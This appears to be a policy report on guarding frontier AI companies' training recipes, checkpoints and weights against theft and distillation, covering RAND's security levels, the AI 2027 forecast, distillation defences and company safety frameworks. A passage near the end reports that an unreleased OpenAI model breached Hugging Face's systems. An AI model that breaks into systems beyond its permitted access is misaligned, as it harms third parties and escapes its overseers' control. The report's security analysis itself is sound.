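Researchers constantly use recipes, code and know-how and carry them in their heads, so protecting these restricts daily work much more than protecting weights does. Security experts mostly agree on this but disagree about how much delay the protection is worth. Their advice rests on professional judgement, without measurements of how much theft it would prevent or how much it would slow research. Defences against distillation have been tested more, and they mostly hinder a determined rival without stopping it.

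### What RAND's panel judged

The most detailed advice comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They consulted 20 experts in May 2025, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten in writing, and also held eight interviews. The experts judged which ways of stealing an insight are feasible for attackers with different resources. The catalogue lists 44 attack vectors, or routes by which a secret could get out, 38 of which were in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The six new ones include former employees, people who accidentally reveal something in conversation, and strangers who read a laptop screen in a café.

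The panel worried most about people. It also thought that even an amateur could exploit several of the routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

These ratings come from the experts' yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale. A high rating therefore means that many experts thought an attack possible, but it doesn't show how often such attacks happen or what a thief would gain. The appendix cited for the full scores covers a different subject. Only one panelist specialized in AI research, so the panel's views are a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much its remedies would slow a laboratory down.

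Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to keep a given insight from a given attacker. They don't estimate the harm from any particular theft, and they leave each company to decide which insights justify the effort.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels for weights and five for insights. Each level is meant to stop a particular kind of attacker, and the attackers are the same in both sets. To protect its insights, a company first meets an appropriate level for its weights and then adds the measures in the last column.

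| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Examples of extra measures for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's access | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour |
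| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living on site |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 is comparable to what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, and the company might need government help to reach them. Even at level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attacks it is meant for. They advise companies that may need secure buildings and vetting programmes to start planning early, because these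 can take years to set up.

The security levels for weights and those for insights differ most in how far a company can isolate what it is protecting. From level 2 upwards, a company keeps its weights only on servers and never on laptops, which rules out many attacks. It can't isolate a training method that its researchers discuss every day. A company may also choose different levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

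### Why compartments slow research

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it central because the most valuable insights are often small. A company that can't stop every leak can still keep any single account or employee from exposing everything.

They illustrate the drawback of protection with the company whose training recipe ended up in a chat channel. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of text.

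- At level 1, she opens the recipe in an internal archive and reads all of it.
- At level 2, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary of the part she needs.
- At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer.
- At level 4, two people have to approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.
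- At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and it reaches her on a physical storage device.

Besides causing delays, strict compartments can lead researchers to miss improvements. In Prime Intellect's experiments, Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped when combined, though each hurt on its own. If one change belongs to the data team and the other to the architecture team, compartments make it less likely that anyone will try the pair. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes level 5's ban on working in more than one top compartment especially hard to apply.

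The same dependence between techniques should reduce what a thief gains. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier attempts, its shortfalls compounded, even though it was given a description of each new technique. A thief who gets into one compartment would similarly have some of the methods but not the code that makes them work together.

AI tools can also bypass the limits on who can see what. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee material she has no permission to open. Level 4 bans assistants that run outside the company's own systems. A frontier developer could use its own model instead, but it would still have to restrict what that model can read.

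The experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Specialists in traditional cybersecurity also doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential.

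### The AI 2027 forecast

The *AI 2027* project, which published a scenario of rapid AI progress in April 2025, also tried to define security for secrets. In its security supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) imagines ranking everything a company learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of text, around 1,700 words. A company meets a given security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from getting more than a tenth of that text, about one long paragraph.

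Dean compares this kilobyte with the 2 terabytes that a thief would have to move to steal a model's weights, and puts the difference at around a million times. It is much larger:

$$\frac{2\ \text{terabytes}}{1\ \text{kilobyte}} = \frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{10^{3}} = 2 \times 10^{9}$$

The correct factor of two billion strengthens Dean's point. A company can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data leaves its data centres, but no such limit could keep a single paragraph from getting out.

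But the 10-kilobyte figure is an assumption. That is enough space to hold Step Law's formula for learning rates many times over, but too little for a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. A company also couldn't test itself against this definition, because nobody can reliably rank a month's discoveries as they happen.

Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets, rising to about 2,000 during 2026. He assumed that 0.5% of them were leaking to the other side, a rate based on the Manhattan Project, and that the rate would peak at 1% in 2026. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of leaking, a group of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one leaker. Dean therefore expected companies to reach level 5 for secrets only in 2028, after limiting access to about 100 people and using AI to watch them. Some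 of his forecasts drew on anonymous polls of security professionals, who mostly thought companies would need government help to reach level 5.

One objection is that the forecast leaves out distillation. If RL supplies much of a model's ability, a rival may be able to copy part of it by training its own model on the first model's answers, without stealing the weights or the recipe. The examples that DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1 take up less than a hundredth of Dean's 2 terabytes. An API is supposed to send answers out of the data centre, so a cap on outgoing data designed to protect weights would do little to stop a rival collecting those answers.

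This changes the forecast mainly for models on sale, because office security doesn't stop customers from saving a model's answers. If only employees can use the model, a company able to protect a single paragraph from a top spy agency should be able to keep distillers out too.

Events since April 2025 fit some of Dean's assumptions better than others. He expected Chinese companies to remain about six months behind, which is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, although Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap. He also expected American companies to remain poor at protecting secrets through 2026. That is consistent with reports that Xuechen Li allegedly copied xAI's entire source code and that Cathedral quickly gained access to Anthropic's internal messages.

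However, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are still separate companies with competing models, though Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. The forecast's central event, a Chinese theft of American weights in early 2027, isn't due yet. The largest transfers that American companies have reported went through customer accounts, which the forecast doesn't cover.

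### Whether to guard more than the weights

In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage argues against trying to protect everything. By "security doomers" he means people who think that nobody can keep AI systems safe from a determined state, or that trying would slow research too much. He thinks they are right about most algorithmic secrets, which one person can remember and pass on in a sentence or two, but wrong about weights.

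Like RAND, Brundage argues that weights are easier to guard because the files are large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which companies protect successfully although billions of people depend on them every day. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better protection, including chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs. He points out that secrets are valuable only to someone with the hardware to use them, and that hardware is easier to control.

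*Lock Down the Labs*, from the earlier *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the opposing case. It argues that America's investment in AI will be wasted if China can steal either the weights or the key algorithmic secrets, and that AI companies are wrong to compare their security with that of ordinary start-ups.

That claim is too strong for most secrets. A stolen recipe seems to save a rival weeks or months, and only if the rival has the chips to use it. But Brundage's hardware argument is also weaker when the thief is a large company or a government, which may already have plenty of chips.

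A simple calculation shows when protection is worth its delay. If it slows research by a fraction *s*, the company loses 12*s* months of progress a year. To preserve its lead over one rival, the protection has to satisfy

$$p \times t > 12s$$

where *p* is the number of thefts it prevents each year and *t* is how many months each theft would have saved the rival. A 10% slowdown costs 1.2 months a year. If a stolen recipe saves six to ten weeks, as the comparison with the Soviet bomb suggested, the protection breaks even by preventing one theft every 14 to 23 months. Brundage's example of an unaffordable measure is one that slows a company by 50%. That would cost six months a year, nearly the whole average lead over Chinese companies.

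This leaves out other harms, such as a stolen technique that makes a dangerous capability cheaper. It also leaves out competitors that gain on the company by not adopting the same rules, whether or not anyone steals from it. Still, it supports Brundage's objection to the most restrictive levels. It is not a reason to reject level 2, which costs little, and Brundage accepts that some secrets are worth protecting for a while.

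### Detecting and confusing distillers

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three measures against distillation: detecting it, altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing information between companies. The executive summary of their advisory gives no evidence of how well these measures work and no estimate of the burden they place on ordinary customers.

**Detecting bulk use.** Providers can look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, or new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Detection finds campaigns but is less effective at ending them. Alibaba, for example, quickly moved to new accounts. Detection is also difficult when resellers are involved.

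Protection can harm users through mistakes and lost privacy. A start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular can look much like a distiller, and a provider may have to inspect their requests or ask for proof of identity to tell them apart. Published figures for the cost of monitoring are rare. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That monitoring watches the company's own models, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of monitoring customers. Counting requests per account would take far less computing.

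**Altering answers.** A provider can give suspected distillers subtly worse training material. Small student models learned very little from Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces, but Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made up for most of the damage done by an earlier defence of this kind. The agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

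Altering the answers sent to suspected distillers can harm wrongly flagged customers more than banning them would. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every 1,000 accounts, it flags about one distiller and ten honest customers. A banned customer can complain, but a customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out why their software fails. The risk is smaller if the provider changes only the displayed reasoning, not the final answer.

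**Sharing intelligence.** Distillers spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so each company sees only part of a campaign. A blocked distiller can also go elsewhere, as Z.ai did when Fable's safeguards spoiled its results. Companies could spot an operator sooner by pooling their evidence, but exchanging customer information with competitors raises problems of privacy and competition law. No published before-and-after comparison shows whether sharing has reduced how much distillers collect.

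### Limiting access to recipes and checkpoints

Two cases offer some support for limiting access to recipes. Google and xAI had both apparently given employees very broad access. If the companies had followed level 2's rule of sharing research only with those who need it, Linwei Ding at Google and Li at xAI would probably have had less to copy. The rule would have done less to stop Li from telling a new employer what he remembered.

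Monitoring also helped in Li's case, because xAI noticed the alleged copying in time to keep him from starting his new job. If a spy sent files straight to a foreign government, the company would have no such chance to intervene. This kind of monitoring reduces researchers' privacy, but reviewing logs slows their work much less than compartments do.

Checkpoints are easier to protect than recipes because they are files of weights. A company can keep them on the same servers as the finished model, encrypt them and require two people to approve any transfer. Most researchers who want to test a checkpoint can query it through an internal interface, though those who study a model's internal workings need more direct access. The main difficulty is the number of checkpoints, since a company that protects every one like its final weights may have to keep track of hundreds of files or delete most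 of them. Deleting them saves storage but leaves researchers fewer to study.

None of the companies in these cases protected its checkpoints this way, so the cases don't show whether it works. Mistral did the opposite when it let an early customer hold the compressed copy that leaked as Miqu.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

A company can also decide not to sell its best model. Outsiders then can't collect that model's answers, and they get fewer clues about what it can do. This prevents distillation more completely than any detector, but it has the largest drawbacks. Customers lose a useful product, outside researchers can't examine the model, and the company gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips. Limiting the model to vetted customers would reduce these losses but would leave distillers some accounts to target.

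The benefit of keeping a model internal lasts only until the company releases it or a competitor releases an equally good one. The benefit also shrinks if the company uses the internal model to train a smaller one for sale, because rivals can then distil the smaller one. Employees and intruders can still steal the internal model's weights or training recipe.

A model can cause harm even while it is kept internal. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems.

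### What company safety frameworks cover

Frontier companies publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. On theft, those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all concentrate on weights, and none treats training recipes as a separate asset with its own security levels, whereas RAND does. The frameworks are about catastrophic harm, so the companies may protect recipes as trade secrets under other policies.

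The term for theft in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is "theft of model weights". For models that can automate large parts of research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND's level 4, but it doesn't commit to adopting it alone. Anthropic also gave model weight security its own appendix in the first Risk Report under the current policy.

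Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. This could protect much more than weights, and it should make it easier to catch someone copying a recipe. But the logs would also be a valuable target for thieves, because together they would form a detailed record of the company's work. NBC Miami reported that an earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, included a promise to search offices for hidden devices. Such searches protect conversations, through which a small insight can easily leak.

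Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) bases its recommended protection for a model's weights on what the model can do. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends "level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with additions such as teams that look for insider threats. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could replace any of its AI research teams. The framework also mentions checking training data for tampering, which is a different problem from theft.

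In its reasoning about level 3, Google expects the acceleration to come from models combined with the company's other systems, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. Google treats this as a reason to avoid very costly protection for the weights. This is also a reason to protect the other systems, but the framework sets no security level for them.

Linking security to tested ability could also leave early checkpoints underprotected. A base model reasons poorly, so it might score below the threshold even though a capable thief could finish training it. Google says it tests various checkpoints, tries to account for improvements that others could make, and may apply stronger security than the framework requires. A company could avoid this problem by protecting each checkpoint according to what the finished model will probably be able to do.

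OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the widest range of assets, listing model weights, training data and customer data as critical. OpenAI promises encryption, detailed logging and approval by several people for unreleased weights, which should include checkpoints. It also promises to screen and monitor staff, which would help protect recipes, though the framework doesn't list them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older set of rules, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches the "Critical" threshold. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting these rules after finding that its Astra system might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.
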